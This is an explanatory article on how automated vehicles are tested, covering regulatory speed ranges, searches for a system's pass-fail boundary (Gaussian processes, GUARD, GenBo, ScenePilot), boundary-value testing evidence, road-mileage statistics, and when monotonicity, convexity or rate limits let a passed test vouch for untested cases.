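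### Fixed speeds or a whole range

A rule must also specify which speeds testers may use. Regulation 157 sets requirements for whole ranges of speeds. Its cut-in rule applies at every closing speed, and the system must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle from any speed up to its maximum.

The US standard for automatic emergency braking, FMVSS 127, does much the same for ordinary new cars. It covers systems that brake by themselves when a collision is imminent. The version issued in 2024 gave carmakers until September 2029 to comply. Its test with a stationary car ahead allows any approach speed from 10 to 80 km/h. In US vehicle standards, "any" means that the regulator may choose the value within the range, so a carmaker can't prepare its system for a few known speeds and neglect the rest.

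In the braking tests that Euro NCAP used around 2020 to rate the safety of new cars, a car that avoided the obstacle was tested again at a speed 10 km/h higher. If it collided, the testers went back 5 km/h and continued in smaller steps. This method requires fewer runs on a test track and makes cars easy to compare. But a car that passed at 30 and 40 km/h was not tested at 35, so the procedure relied on the assumption that the car would also avoid the obstacle at speeds in between.

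Even when a rule covers a range of speeds, the regulator can test only some of them. The advantage of such a rule is that the manufacturer is responsible for every speed in the range and doesn't know which ones the regulator will test.

The new UN rules for fully automated driving require broader evidence. They take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Manufacturers must have their safety procedures audited, carry out credible tests and present structured evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk, as Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) reports. They must also monitor the cars in service. Regulation 157 also uses the phrase "unreasonable risk", which it defines as more risk than a competently and carefully driven manual car would pose. If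 regulators read the new rules the same way, they will need a good account of what a careful driver does in many more situations than a cut-in on a motorway.

### Searching for the system's own limit

Neither physics nor a model driver can locate the pass-fail boundary of a particular system. Engineers have to search for it by running tests.

The search is simple when only one parameter varies. Suppose a car merges safely when the approaching car is 60 metres away and causes a collision at 40. The engineer tests 50 metres, then the middle of whichever half still contains the change, and so on. Eleven tests locate the boundary to within a centimetre. This is called binary search, and it assumes that the results change only once between 40 and 60 metres. If the car also failed from 52 to 54 metres, the search could finish without testing that range.

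With several parameters, the boundary is a surface and there is no single middle to test. A common solution is a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts the result of an untested case from the results of similar ones. The engineer needs a measure of similarity that falls as two cases get further apart, so that the prediction depends most on the nearest tested cases. The method also calculates the prediction's uncertainty, which is close to zero next to a tested case and much larger far from any.

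Batsch, Daneshkhah and colleagues (2019), in *Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, applied this to a simulated car approaching the end of a traffic jam on a bend. They varied the speeds of the test car and the last car in the jam, and the angle the radar covered, which affects how early the system detects the jam. They classified each run as a collision or no collision, and used the Gaussian process to estimate the probability of each outcome.

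After being trained on 90 runs, the model correctly predicted the outcomes of all ten further runs in one experiment and nine of ten in another. It placed one point of the boundary where the approaching car travels at 47.25 km/h, the traffic jam moves at 15.5 km/h and the radar angle is 12.25 degrees. The nearest run on one side of that point, with an angle of 11.36 degrees, ended in a collision. The nearest run on the other side, with an angle of 13.33 degrees, did not.

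Because Batsch and colleagues chose all their test cases in advance, many runs were far from the boundary and did little to locate it. They proposed that a later version use the results of earlier tests to choose new ones near the boundary.

### Choosing the next test

*Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tu, Suo and colleagues, 2023) describes such a method, called GUARD. It predicts the smallest distance between the car under test and any other vehicle during a run, rather than only whether the car passes or fails. A run passes if that distance is at least 1 metre.

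For each untested case, the Gaussian process gives a predicted distance μ and an uncertainty σ. GUARD runs the case with the highest value of

0.5σ − |μ − 1|

The first term favours uncertain cases, and the second favours cases whose predicted distance is close to the 1-metre limit. The table applies the formula to three made-up cases.

| Case | Predicted distance | Uncertainty | Score | Probability of a pass |
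|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1 m | 0.1 m | −0.05 | 84% |
| B | 2 m | 3 m | 0.5 | 63% |
| C | 6 m | 3 m | −3.5 | 95% |

GUARD would run case B next. Case A is closer to the limit, but its result is already fairly well known. The prediction for case C is as uncertain as the one for B, but C would probably pass even if its prediction were far off. After the run, GUARD updates its predictions and recalculates the scores. Once it has used its test budget, it labels a case as a pass or a fail if the estimated probability of that result is at least 70%, and otherwise as unknown, which is how it would label B without another test.

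Tu and colleagues tested GUARD on ten scenarios, including cut-ins, merges and lane changes. Each scenario had five parameters, and they used 1,000 runs per scenario. They compared GUARD with a regular grid, which had to be very coarse because even four values per parameter make 1,024 combinations.

| | Grid | GUARD |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all cases labelled pass or fail | 87.7% | 94.3% |
| Share of failing cases correctly labelled | 25.0% | 58.9% |
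| Share of predicted passes that were really failures | 18.9% | 5.9% |

GUARD is clearly better here, though the grid did well when the scenario had only one or two parameters. GUARD is still not good enough to be the only basis for approving a car, because about one in seventeen of the cases it labelled safe was a failure, and it missed about 40% of the failing cases or left them as unknown. It may be more useful for comparing versions of the same software. When Tu and colleagues made the driving policy more aggressive, the share of cases GUARD labelled as failures rose from 18.5% to 24.0%, and they could then identify cases that only the new version failed.

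The method assumes that the smallest distance changes smoothly from one case to the next. This is often reasonable, since moving another car by 10 centimetres usually makes little difference. But a car at a merge may switch from waiting to going, and the distance can then jump. A Gaussian process fitted to the smooth stretches on both sides can give a wrong prediction with low uncertainty at the switch.

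The experiment could not fully test this assumption. To save simulation time, Tu and colleagues ran each scenario on a fine grid beforehand and estimated the results in between by drawing straight lines between neighboring grid points. They used these estimates as the correct answers. If the real car had a pocket of failures narrower than the grid spacing, those answers would not have included it, and the experiment would not have counted it as an error if GUARD missed it.

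### Boundaries as training material

A search can also produce examples for improving the system. Biagiola and Tonella (2023) developed GenBo for this purpose in *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems*. They tested GenBo, which leaves the road unchanged and changes only the car's starting conditions, on Dave-2, a neural network that steers a car along a lane using camera images.

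GenBo begins with a position, speed and direction from which the network drives safely. It then makes the start harder in small steps by moving the car away from the centre of the lane, increasing its speed or turning it further from the direction of the road. A binary search along these steps finds two nearly identical starts, one from which the car stays in its lane for 12.5 seconds and one from which it doesn't. In one pair, the starts differed only in speed, which was about 24 km/h in the safe start and 27 km/h in the other.

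The network had driven this track without a mistake from the normal starting position. Even so, GenBo found about six such pairs per search for the best-trained version of the network and about eleven for the least trained.

Biagiola and Tonella then used an autopilot that knew the exact shape of the track to drive from the starts where the network had failed. They added its steering to the training data and retrained the network. On eight new tracks, the average success rate rose from 18.8% to 32.5% for the best-trained version and from 8.8% to 32.8% for the next best. Both still drove perfectly on the original track.

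The results behind these averages vary widely. The best-trained version improved from 23% to 78% on one track, but it failed every time on the mirror image of its training track, both before and after. Some of the improvement may also be due to having more data. Biagiola and Tonella compared GenBo with a simpler search, not with the same amount of extra ordinary driving, so it's unclear how much the boundary cases contributed.

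GenBo relies on each step making the start harder. Biagiola and Tonella checked this by measuring how far the car strayed from the centre of its lane, and found that the distance tended to grow with each step. There can be exceptions, though, and if the result changes several times along the way, GenBo finds only one of the changes. The simulator also did not behave identically on every run, which blurred the boundary. GenBo therefore ran each start three more times and kept a pair only if the two results differed in at least two of those runs.

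### Between the system's limit and the physical one

ScenePilot, which appeared in May 2026, searches for survivable cases that the system still fails, using two of the limits together. It trains a second driving policy to control another vehicle and cause trouble for the car under test. At each moment, ScenePilot estimates how likely a crash is and whether braking or steering could still prevent one. The training rewards the second policy for raising the risk while the car under test can comfortably avoid a crash, and for backing off when a crash is about to become unavoidable.

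Ruan and colleagues tested it in eight types of traffic situation. The cars under test crashed in 89.3% of runs, compared with 83.1% with the strongest earlier method. However, the drivers were very simple, and each received only four numbers: its speed, rate of turning, distance to the next point on its route, and whether there was a vehicle in front.

More capable systems crashed much less often. The researchers generated 100 left turns across oncoming traffic and tested seven driving systems on them. The simulator's built-in autopilot crashed in 11% of the turns and the end-to-end TransFuser in 16%, while the simple drivers crashed in 57% to 88%. Cases close to one system's limit can thus be well inside another's, so an engineer who changes the software has to search again for cases near the new limit.

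The generated cases also worked as training material. On routes it had not trained on, one of the simple drivers crashed in 85.4% of the dangerous test scenes before the extra training and in 7.2% afterwards. But the researchers trained it separately for each type of situation, so the result does not describe a single driver that can handle all eight. They also warn that training heavily on extreme cases can make a system worse at normal driving.

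ScenePilot doesn't predict the outcomes of cases it hasn't run, so it doesn't need GUARD's assumption of smoothness. But a region may show no crashes because the troublemaker never learned to reach it. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments used fixed routes and that most of the variety was in the few seconds around the conflict. An engineer can use the crashes ScenePilot produces to find and fix faults, but would need GUARD or a similar method to estimate how much of the parameter space is safe.

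## Why do extreme cases expose faults that ordinary tests miss?

A car can drive for months without trouble and still cause a collision in its first boundary test. This is partly because faults tend to lie where the software switches from one behaviour to another, and few ordinary tests come close to those points. Dangerous moments are also rare in ordinary traffic, where even a car that merges badly gets through most merges by luck.

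### Faults near a switch

Suppose an engineer has written the merging rule by hand. The car goes first if the approaching car is at least a certain distance away, and otherwise it waits. If the car under test is 20 metres from the merge point and travelling at 5 m/s, and the two cars must never both be within 5 metres of that point, the correct distance is 51.4 metres. The engineer enters 45 by mistake. The car still correctly waits when the approaching car is 30 metres away and goes when it is 100 metres away. It makes a dangerous decision only when the approaching car is between 45 and 51.4 metres away.

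Those distances make up 2% of the range from 0 to 320 metres. A tester who picks distances at random needs about 150 tests for a 95% chance of catching the mistake, but one test at 51 metres is enough. If the engineer had entered 50.4, a metre short, the tester would need about 960 random tests, and the single test at 51 metres would still catch the mistake.

Reid (1997), in *Software Component Testing*, measured this effect in an aircraft software system of about 20,000 lines that was already in service. Reid used the system's fault reports to identify mistakes that tests of single modules could have caught, then calculated each testing technique's probability of catching them.

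In most earlier experiments, the result depended partly on which test values people happened to choose. Reid avoided this by working out, for each faulty module, every input that would make it fail and every input that a technique would allow a tester to choose. The overlap between the two gives the probability of detection. In the speed check that wrongly uses "less than 50", equivalence partitioning allows any of 51 speeds as the test of the lower class, and only one of them reveals the mistake, so the probability is 1 in 51. Boundary-value analysis is certain to catch it.

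| Technique | Mean probability of detecting a fault | Tests per module |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary-value analysis | 0.79 | 13.6 |
| Equivalence partitioning | 0.33 | 7.6 |
| Random testing, to match equivalence partitioning | 0.33 | 8 |
| Random testing, to match boundary-value analysis | 0.79 | about 50,000 |

Boundary-value analysis used nearly twice as many tests as equivalence partitioning, but that can't explain much of its lead, since random testing needed thousands of times as many tests to match it. A likely explanation is that some faults affected far more inputs than others. Eight random tests have a 57% chance of catching a fault that affects one input in ten. If the fault affects one input in 10,000, the chance is less than 0.1%, and even 50,000 tests raise it only to about 99%.

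Three of the faults distorted the averages. The developers had run tests covering every branch of the code, which should have caught all three, but wrong values in the test set-up hid them. Reid left these faults out of a second analysis, which also used the smallest set of tests that each technique allows. Boundary-value analysis then averaged 0.75 and equivalence partitioning 0.16.

Reid warned against applying these figures to other software. They come from a single system, because the analysis took too long to repeat on others. The developers' earlier tests had also removed many of the easier faults, so the figures measure what each technique adds to such testing rather than how well it works alone. Boundary-value analysis would also have missed some of the faults however carefully the tester applied it.

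### Rare danger

Road testing is slow because most miles contain nothing difficult. A short calculation shows how slow. Suppose a car has the same small probability F of failing on every mile. The probability that it drives n miles without a failure is (1 − F)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − F) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

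When F is small, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F, so

F ≈ 3/n

A million miles without a failure supports, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about three per million miles, but it doesn't show that the rate is close to zero. If the true rate were higher than that bound, the car would have had less than a 5% chance of driving that far without a failure.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this calculation to road deaths in *Driving to safety*, a RAND Corporation study. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. To show that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. Human drivers would average three deaths over that distance, so having none would be fairly strong evidence. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. If one death occurred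 along the way, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

Showing that the car is safer than human drivers takes much longer. If its true death rate is 20% lower than theirs, testers would need more than 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating an improvement with 95% confidence. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 124 deaths and the self-driving cars about 99. The difference is 25, while chance alone typically moves the self-driving count up or down by about 10, so a much shorter test could easily miss the improvement. If the car were only 5% better, testers would need 215 billion miles.

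Kalra and Paddock made the same estimates for injuries and crashes, which are much more common.

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Failure-free miles to show a rate no higher than this | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to show an improvement, if the true rate is 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

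Road data can answer some questions, such as whether a company's self-driving cars crash less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of about 50 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Over that distance, Waymo's cars had roughly 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 203, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

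Waymo has also nearly covered the distance in RAND's first estimate for deaths. According to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026), Waymo's cars have driven 271 million miles without a driver, and the company calculates that they had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. But most of those miles came after the company had put driverless cars on public roads, so they could not have informed that decision.

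A bigger fleet collects miles faster. Kalra and Paddock estimated in a RAND report that measuring a death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for a hundred cars. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* calculated that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day for 250 days a year, would need only 14 years. But the larger fleet would have to drive just as many miles, and far more people would share the road with cars that nobody had yet shown to be safe. Kalra and Paddock add that even confirming a change in the cars' performance takes many millions of miles, which is a problem because developers keep updating the software.

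Boundary tests avoid most of the driving needed to find a rare fault by starting at the dangerous moment. Suppose a tight merge comes up once in 10,000 miles, and a fault makes the car crash in one tight merge out of ten. That means one crash in about 100,000 miles, and engineers would have to drive the car for 300,000 miles to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault. In simulation they can set up the tight merge every time, and 29 runs give them the same chance. To turn the result into a crash rate, they still need to know how often such merges occur on the road.

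### Passing by luck

Even when a car meets other traffic, it may avoid a collision without any skill. In Li and colleagues' merge example, two cars that hold the same speed can collide only if their distances to the merge point differ by at most 10 metres.

Suppose a car merges without checking for traffic on the main road, and fails the test if its distance from the merge point at the start is within 10 metres of the other car's. If each car is equally likely to start anywhere from 0 to 200 metres from the merge point, their distances differ by 10 metres or less in just under 10% of tests. The faulty car therefore passes about 90% of tests and has a 36% chance of passing ten in a row. If the engineer always sets the two distances within 10 metres of each other, it fails every time.

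A car can also pass a traffic light test by luck. If it is travelling at 10 m/s and is 50 metres from a light that will stay green for another 10 seconds, it gets through without changing speed, whether it responds to traffic lights or ignores them. To find out which it does, the engineer has to turn the light yellow while the car is too far away to get through in time.

Li and colleagues also describe a car that follows another along a motorway. It can travel a long way safely with one simple rule for keeping a gap from the car ahead, and a scoring system that rewards distance travelled would count this as a success. They conclude that the incident rates published by self-driving car companies may be superficial, and that the important measures are how many conflicts the cars met and how they handled them.

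That criticism is too strong when the car is compared with human drivers on similar roads, because people also drive many uneventful miles. A car that collided in one merge out of ten would soon have a very high crash rate. Luck is much more misleading when a tester counts passes in a few dozen random scenarios or a short drive.

### Dividing up the inputs is not enough

Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, found that dividing the inputs into classes and testing each one does surprisingly little to solve these problems. They used mathematical models to compare choosing inputs at random from the whole range with choosing them at random within each class, keeping the total number of tests the same. In one set of simulations, they varied the number of classes, the failure rates and how alike the inputs in a class were. Testing by class always did better,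 but random testing across the whole range was always at least 80% as effective.

The merge with the wrong threshold shows why. Suppose the tester can afford ten tests.

| Where the ten tests go | Chance of finding the fault |
|---|---|
| At random from 0 to 320 m | 18% |
| One in each of ten equal classes, 32 m wide | 20% |
| At random within 10 m of the correct limit | 98% |

Equal classes spread the ten tests evenly, but nine of them fall where the car behaves correctly. Tests near the limit do much better because the tester chose them knowing where a mistake is likely. Hamlet and Taylor reached the same conclusion from their models, in which classes gave a clear advantage only when they concentrated tests in regions with a high failure rate.

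Reid's results fit quite well with this earlier work, although *Automated black-box boundary value detection* (Dobslaw, Feldt and de Oliveira Neto, 2023) describes the evidence on boundary testing as unclear because the results seem to contradict it. Reid also found that equivalence partitioning was hardly better than random testing, since eight random tests matched it. Boundary-value analysis did better because it directs tests to the places where programmers tend to make mistakes.

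Hamlet and Taylor suggested taking this further with "suspicion testing", in which the tester spends more effort on code that an inexperienced programmer wrote, that has failed before, that someone changed late in the project or that makes a designer uneasy. They also thought that dividing the inputs was the only way to look for catastrophic failures, which may be so rare that users would otherwise discover them too late.

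But tests that are good at finding faults are poor evidence that few faults remain. Once developers have fixed the mistakes a set of tests revealed, passing the same tests again shows mainly that those mistakes are gone. To be confident that a program will rarely fail in everyday use, developers need to test it on many inputs that resemble everyday use. For 99% confidence, the 3 in the zero-failure rule becomes 4.6, so showing that a program fails less than once in a million uses takes 4.6 million successful tests. Hamlet and Taylor calculated that 100 successful tests, one in each of 100 classes, support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 25.

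Similarly, if a car has passed a hundred boundary tests, the engineer can draw conclusions about other cases only with a reason to think that its success carries over to them, such as evidence that the car is consistent.

The number of failures can also be misleading. Li and colleagues report that one test generator produced 330 scenarios, of which 52 ended in an accident. Only four of those 52 were distinct, and the rest varied only in details that did not affect the car under test.

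### Thresholds nobody wrote down

The faults Reid studied were in code that people had written. In a trained network, no line of code sets the merging distance to 45 metres, so nobody can mistype it. A network also usually runs the same calculations on every input, so a tester can't divide the inputs by following separate branches of the code for waiting and going. For the same reason, a single camera image may run every line.

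The network still waits in some cases and goes in others, so it must switch between the two somewhere. Li and colleagues found failures at that switch in real systems. Training determines where the switch lies, and no document records it. It could move with things that should make no difference, such as the colour of the approaching car, and there could be more than one switch along the same range of distances.

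A network trained on human driving may also make mistakes near the feasible limit, because sensible drivers avoid merges with no room to spare and its training data therefore contains few of them. But the network could be just as unreliable in any other situations that are rare in its training data, including physically easy ones. Suspicion testing of a network would have to cover those situations too.

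An engineer can still place tests at the calculated feasible limit, whatever software is driving, but has to search for the point where a neural network switches from one decision to another. Dobslaw and colleagues built a program that looks for pairs of similar inputs that produce very different outputs, without needing the code or a specification. For example, it would give a very high score to a pair in which a car waits when the approaching car is 47 metres away but goes when it is 47.1 metres away. They tried the method on 613 functions with numerical inputs from the standard library of the programming language Julia. It found likely boundaries in more than 70% of them, and one boundary showed that a function did not match its documentation.

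Such a search finds where the car's behaviour changes, and the engineer must then compare that point with the calculated limit to tell whether it is correct. In the merge with a 5-metre gap, a car that switches to going at 47 metres has a fault, because going is safe only from 51.4 metres.

Some tests still belong away from the boundaries. Dobslaw and colleagues cite a 2019 comparison of several ways to generate tests from a formal model of a program. The method that caught the most small, deliberately planted faults drew half its tests from the boundaries and half from inside the classes.

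## When does passing a hard test imply passing the easier ones?

Suppose a car has merged safely ahead of traffic 55 metres away, which is close to its limit. An engineer can conclude that it will also merge safely when the traffic is 70 metres away only if a safe manoeuvre exists in that easier case and the car will carry one out. The engineer can use physics to prove that the manoeuvre exists, but has to assume that the car's driving policy will carry it out.

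This example uses the same numbers as the earlier merge. The car under test starts 20 metres from the merge point at 5 m/s and can accelerate at 2 m/s². The other car approaches at 15 m/s, and the two must never both be within 5 metres of the merge point. The car under test can go first if the other car starts at least 51.4 metres from the merge point.

### What physics can prove

Take the movements with which the car went first in the harder case, and replay them exactly in the easier one. Let s be the distance the car under test has travelled beyond the merge point, y the distance the approaching car still has to cover to reach that point, and z the distance from the merge point to the vehicle ahead. Once the car has merged,

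gap behind = s + y

gap ahead = z − s

The replay leaves s unchanged, and in the easier case y and z are at least as large at every moment. Both gaps are therefore at least as large as before, so a manoeuvre that was safe stays safe. The same argument applies to an approaching car that starts from the same place but drives more slowly, because it is further away at every later moment.

A car that passes the hard test by waiting also passes the easier ones. It can still stop before the merge point and wait for the other car to pass, though this may take longer.

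The proof doesn't cover a car that merges behind the other one at a fixed time. For that car, extra distance can turn a pass into a failure.

Control theory has a similar restriction. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) covers systems that preserve the order between two starting points throughout a run. Such a system is easier to prove safe if "unsafe" means exceeding a threshold, such as a maximum drug concentration, but according to the paper, not every danger has this form. Going first at a merge does, because an approaching car is dangerous only if it is too close. If a car merges at a fixed time, however, the dangerous distances lie between two safe ranges.

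### What depends on the software

A policy could wait when the approaching car is less than 51.4 metres away, accelerate fully when it is between 51.4 and 65 metres away, and hold its speed when it is more than 65 metres away.

| Approaching car starts at | What the car does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 55 m | accelerates at 2 m/s² | pass |
| 70 m | holds 5 m/s | **fail** |
| 90 m | holds 5 m/s | pass |

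At 70 metres, both cars are close to the merge point between 4.3 and 5 seconds after the start. Full acceleration would have worked, as the proof guarantees, but the policy did something else. The inference from 55 to 70 metres can therefore be wrong even if the proof is correct.

The missing assumption is consistency. Li and colleagues call it rationality, after a principle in artificial intelligence. Under this principle, if a system has a goal and has identified an act that will achieve it, it performs that act. Li and colleagues say openly that they assume this to simplify their analysis. The assumption is quite demanding, because the car has to work out which act will succeed in each new case.

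Whether a car is consistent also depends on what counts as a failure. A car that goes first at 55 metres and waits at 70 is consistent if only collisions count, but inconsistent if needless waiting counts too.

An engineer can build a consistent policy deliberately. For example, the car could accelerate fully whenever the approaching car is at least 51.4 metres away and the road beyond is clear enough, and wait otherwise. It would then repeat the same manoeuvre in every easier case, so the proof would apply directly. However, it would also accelerate hard on a nearly empty road, and a designer who wants a smoother ride has to show that each gentler manoeuvre is safe too. Li and colleagues think that traditional design could achieve consistency, at least in theory, but find it difficult to imagine a guarantee for end-to-end systems. Testing can't guarantee consistency, because a car that behaves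 consistently in a hundred pairs of tests may not do so in the next pair, and several real driving systems are inconsistent.

### More room but worse odds

The policy also depends on what the sensors detect, and sensors often work less well at a distance. *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that can be calculated by hand. A car approaches an obstacle at 11 m/s and checks for it once a second. At a distance of d metres, the probability of detection is 1 − d/20. Each time the car detects the obstacle, it brakes and loses up to 10 m/s.

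From 13 metres, the car has a 35% chance of detecting the obstacle at the first check. If it does, a second later it is 2 metres away and still moving at 1 m/s, and it has one more check, with a 90% chance of success, in which to finish stopping. If it misses the obstacle at the first check, it crashes. Its chance of stopping in time is

0.35 × 0.9 = 31.5%

From 14 metres, the chance at the first check is only 30%. If the car detects the obstacle then, it has room for two more checks, with success rates of 85% and 90%, so it almost always stops:

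0.30 × (0.85 + 0.15 × 0.9) ≈ 29.6%

The extra metre makes the car slightly less safe. Any braking that works from 13 metres would also work from 14, but the car is less likely to start braking. If the detection rate fell more slowly with distance, as 1 − d/40, the more distant start would be safer.

Cleaveland and colleagues found a similar reversal for speed. In their second example, a car brakes at 10 m/s² within 11 metres of an obstacle and at only 3 m/s² farther away, and each check has a 50% chance of detecting the obstacle. Starting 20 metres away, the car has a 50% chance of stopping in time at 9 m/s but only a 34% chance at 8 m/s. After one second, the faster car is 11 metres away and can brake hard, while the slower one is still 12 metres away and can't.

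These examples are artificial, so the researchers also examined a small model of an emergency braking system. They compared 17 pairs of situations in which one should be at least as safe as the other. In 15 pairs, the expected order held however they resolved the model's uncertain steps. In the other two, it held for only 50% and 66% of the possible resolutions, probably because those situations were close to a point where the controller changes how hard it brakes.

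When Cleaveland and colleagues simplified the model by assuming that the order always held, the worst-case collision risk came out as 1.0% instead of 1.4%. They reasonably conclude that an order that holds most of the time is still useful for estimating risk. It is weaker evidence that an untested case is safe, because that case may be an exception.

### Passing at every corner

Some parameters don't run from easy to hard. For example, a car can start too far left or too far right in its lane, and neither is a harder version of the other. For such parameters, an engineer might instead rely on the set of passing cases being convex, which means that every case on the straight line between any two passing cases also passes.

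With two parameters, the range of test cases is a rectangle. Suppose the car passes at all four corners. Every point on an edge lies between two corners, so by convexity the car passes there too. Every point inside lies between two points on opposite edges, so the car also passes inside. The same argument works for more parameters. Each added parameter doubles the number of corners, so four parameters need 2⁴ = 16 tests.

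When a car has to stop before a line, the cases it passes form a convex set. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 10 metres to stop from 10 m/s and 40 metres to stop from 20 m/s. Halfway between these two cases, it has 25 metres to stop from 15 m/s and needs only 22.5. The failing cases don't form a convex set. The car fails with 9 metres at 10 m/s and with 39 metres at 20 m/s, but it passes halfway between them, with 24 metres at 15 m/s.

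A merge is harder to test because the car can pass either by waiting or by going. The car with the mistyped threshold of 45 metres passes at 30 metres by waiting and at 100 metres by going, but fails at 50. The engineer could treat waiting and going as two separate sets and test the corners of each, but would first have to find the boundary between them.

### When corners are enough in control theory

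Control engineers have studied corner tests for a different property, stability. A stable system returns to rest after a disturbance. If a gust of wind pushes a car sideways, a stable steering system brings it back to the centre of the lane, while an unstable one makes it swing wider and wider.

For a simple class of systems, called linear, engineers can determine stability from a polynomial. Each root r contributes a movement that changes over time as e^(rt), which dies away if r is negative (or, when r is a complex number, if its real part is negative). The coefficients depend on quantities such as the car's weight, which varies with its load, so an engineer may know only a range for each coefficient and have to check infinitely many polynomials.

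Kharitonov's theorem, from 1978, reduces them to four. If each coefficient can take any value in its range independently of the others, and the leading one is never zero, the whole family is stable exactly when four of its members are. Each of these has every coefficient at one end of its range. For a cubic a₀ + a₁r + a₂r² + a₃r³, which has 16 corners, the four are:

| a₀ | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
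| low | low | high | high |
| high | high | low | low |
| low | high | high | low |
| high | low | low | high |

The cubic also shows why extremes can be enough. If all its coefficients are positive, it is stable exactly when

a₁a₂ > a₀a₃

The hardest case therefore has a₁ and a₂ at their lowest and a₀ and a₃ at their highest, as in the last row. If a₁ and a₂ range from 3 to 4 and a₀ and a₃ from 1 to 2, then even in the hardest case a₁a₂ is 9 and a₀a₃ is only 4, so every cubic in the family is stable. Testing the hardest case is enough to show this, as it would be for a consistent car.

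Engineers can also describe a linear system by a matrix, a grid of numbers that determines how fast each quantity changes. Tests at the extremes are much less reliable for matrices. In the table below, p and q are the two quantities, and the third matrix is the average of the other two.

| Matrix | Rate of change of p | Rate of change of q | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| [[−1, 4], [0, −1]] | −p + 4q | −q | yes |
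| [[−1, 0], [4, −1]] | −p | 4p − q | yes |
| [[−1, 2], [2, −1]] | −p + 2q | 2p − q | **no** |

With the first matrix, q decays to zero whatever p does, and p then decays too. If both start at 1, p rises to about 1.9 before it falls, and after ten seconds it is below 0.01. The second matrix gives the same behavior with p and q swapped. With the average of the two matrices, each quantity makes the other grow, and from the same start both reach about 20 after three seconds and keep growing.

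However, the two stable matrices are only the ends of a line. If the two numbers that link p and q can vary independently from 0 to 4, the possible matrices form a box with four corners. The corner with both numbers at 4 is unstable, so a tester who checked all four corners would find the problem. According to Franzè, Carotenuto and Muraca, in *On the stability of interval matrices*, checking the corners is always enough for two-by-two matrices whose entries vary independently. For larger matrices, it is enough only in special cases, such as symmetric matrices. Two researchers claimed in the 1980s that checking the corners was enough for matrices of any size, but both claims turned out to be wrong.

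Checking more than the corners quickly becomes time-consuming. A four-by-four matrix in which every entry varies has 65,536 corners. In one example, Franzè and colleagues checked the corners in 16 minutes, but estimated that checking the lines joining them would take about 180 days.

Shao and Hou (2010) point out in *A Complete Method for Checking Hurwitz Stability of a Polytope of Matrices* that, for families made by mixing several matrices, even checking the edges may not be enough to show that every mixture is stable. Gurvits and Olshevsky proved in *On the NP-Hardness of Checking Matrix Polytope Stability and Continuous-Time Switching Stability* that checking every mixture is NP-hard when the number of matrices grows with their size, so no method can solve all large cases quickly unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

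Driving tests check for collisions rather than stability, so none of these theorems applies to them directly. But the theorems show that we can infer the cases in between from corner tests only if the system's structure justifies it. Kharitonov's theorem provides that justification for polynomials with independent coefficients. An engineer whose driving network passes at 16 corners still needs a comparable reason to trust it in the cases between them.

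### How quickly can a pass become a failure?

A weaker assumption is that results can't change too quickly from one test case to the next. It requires a score rather than a pass or fail. One option is the safety margin, which is the smallest gap to another vehicle during the run minus the gap required to pass. A run fails when this margin is below zero.

Suppose the margin changes by at most 2 metres for each metre of change in a parameter. A car that passes with a margin of 3 metres then can't fail within 1.5 metres on either side of the tested value. Each such test covers 3 metres, so a range of 40 metres needs 14 tests.

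Four such ranges need 14⁴ = 38,416 tests. This figure depends on several assumptions:

- All four parameters are distances with a range of 40 metres. In the merge one of them is a speed, which would need its own rate.
- Every test leaves a margin of at least 3 metres.
- The margin changes by at most 2 metres even when all four parameters change by a metre at once.

The last assumption greatly affects the number of tests needed. If changing any one parameter by a metre could change the margin by 2 metres, changing all four by a metre could change it by 8. Tests on a regular grid would then have to be 0.75 metres apart, for a total of 54⁴, or about 8.5 million.

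| Assumption | Tests for one parameter | Tests for four |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency, with a harder end to every range | 1 | 1 |
| Convexity | 2 | 16 |
| A limit on how fast the margin changes | 14 | 38,416 |

Galarza-Jimenez, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) note in *Trajectory-based Safety of Monotone Systems* that methods which query a simulator need dense coverage to guarantee safety, and that the amount of data required often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. They need far less data because they assume that the system preserves an order between its states. They used a small number of recorded runs to prove that a population model and a traffic network were safe, but still needed limits on the rate of change to deal with unknown disturbances.

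The engineer also has to know the rate at which the gap behind the merging car changes with the test conditions. If the car under test always makes the same movements, the engineer can calculate this rate from physics. When the approaching car starts one metre further back, the gap is one metre larger throughout. When the approaching car is 1 m/s faster, the gap is about 3 metres smaller by the time the merging car, at full acceleration, has cleared the merge area.

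But the policy may respond to the change. The margin can jump where the car switches from waiting to going, so no limit on the rate of change holds there. GUARD has the same problem. A limit that holds for each step of a simulation may not help much either, because differences can compound. If a difference can grow by 10% per step and there are ten steps a second, it can be 17 times as large after three seconds.

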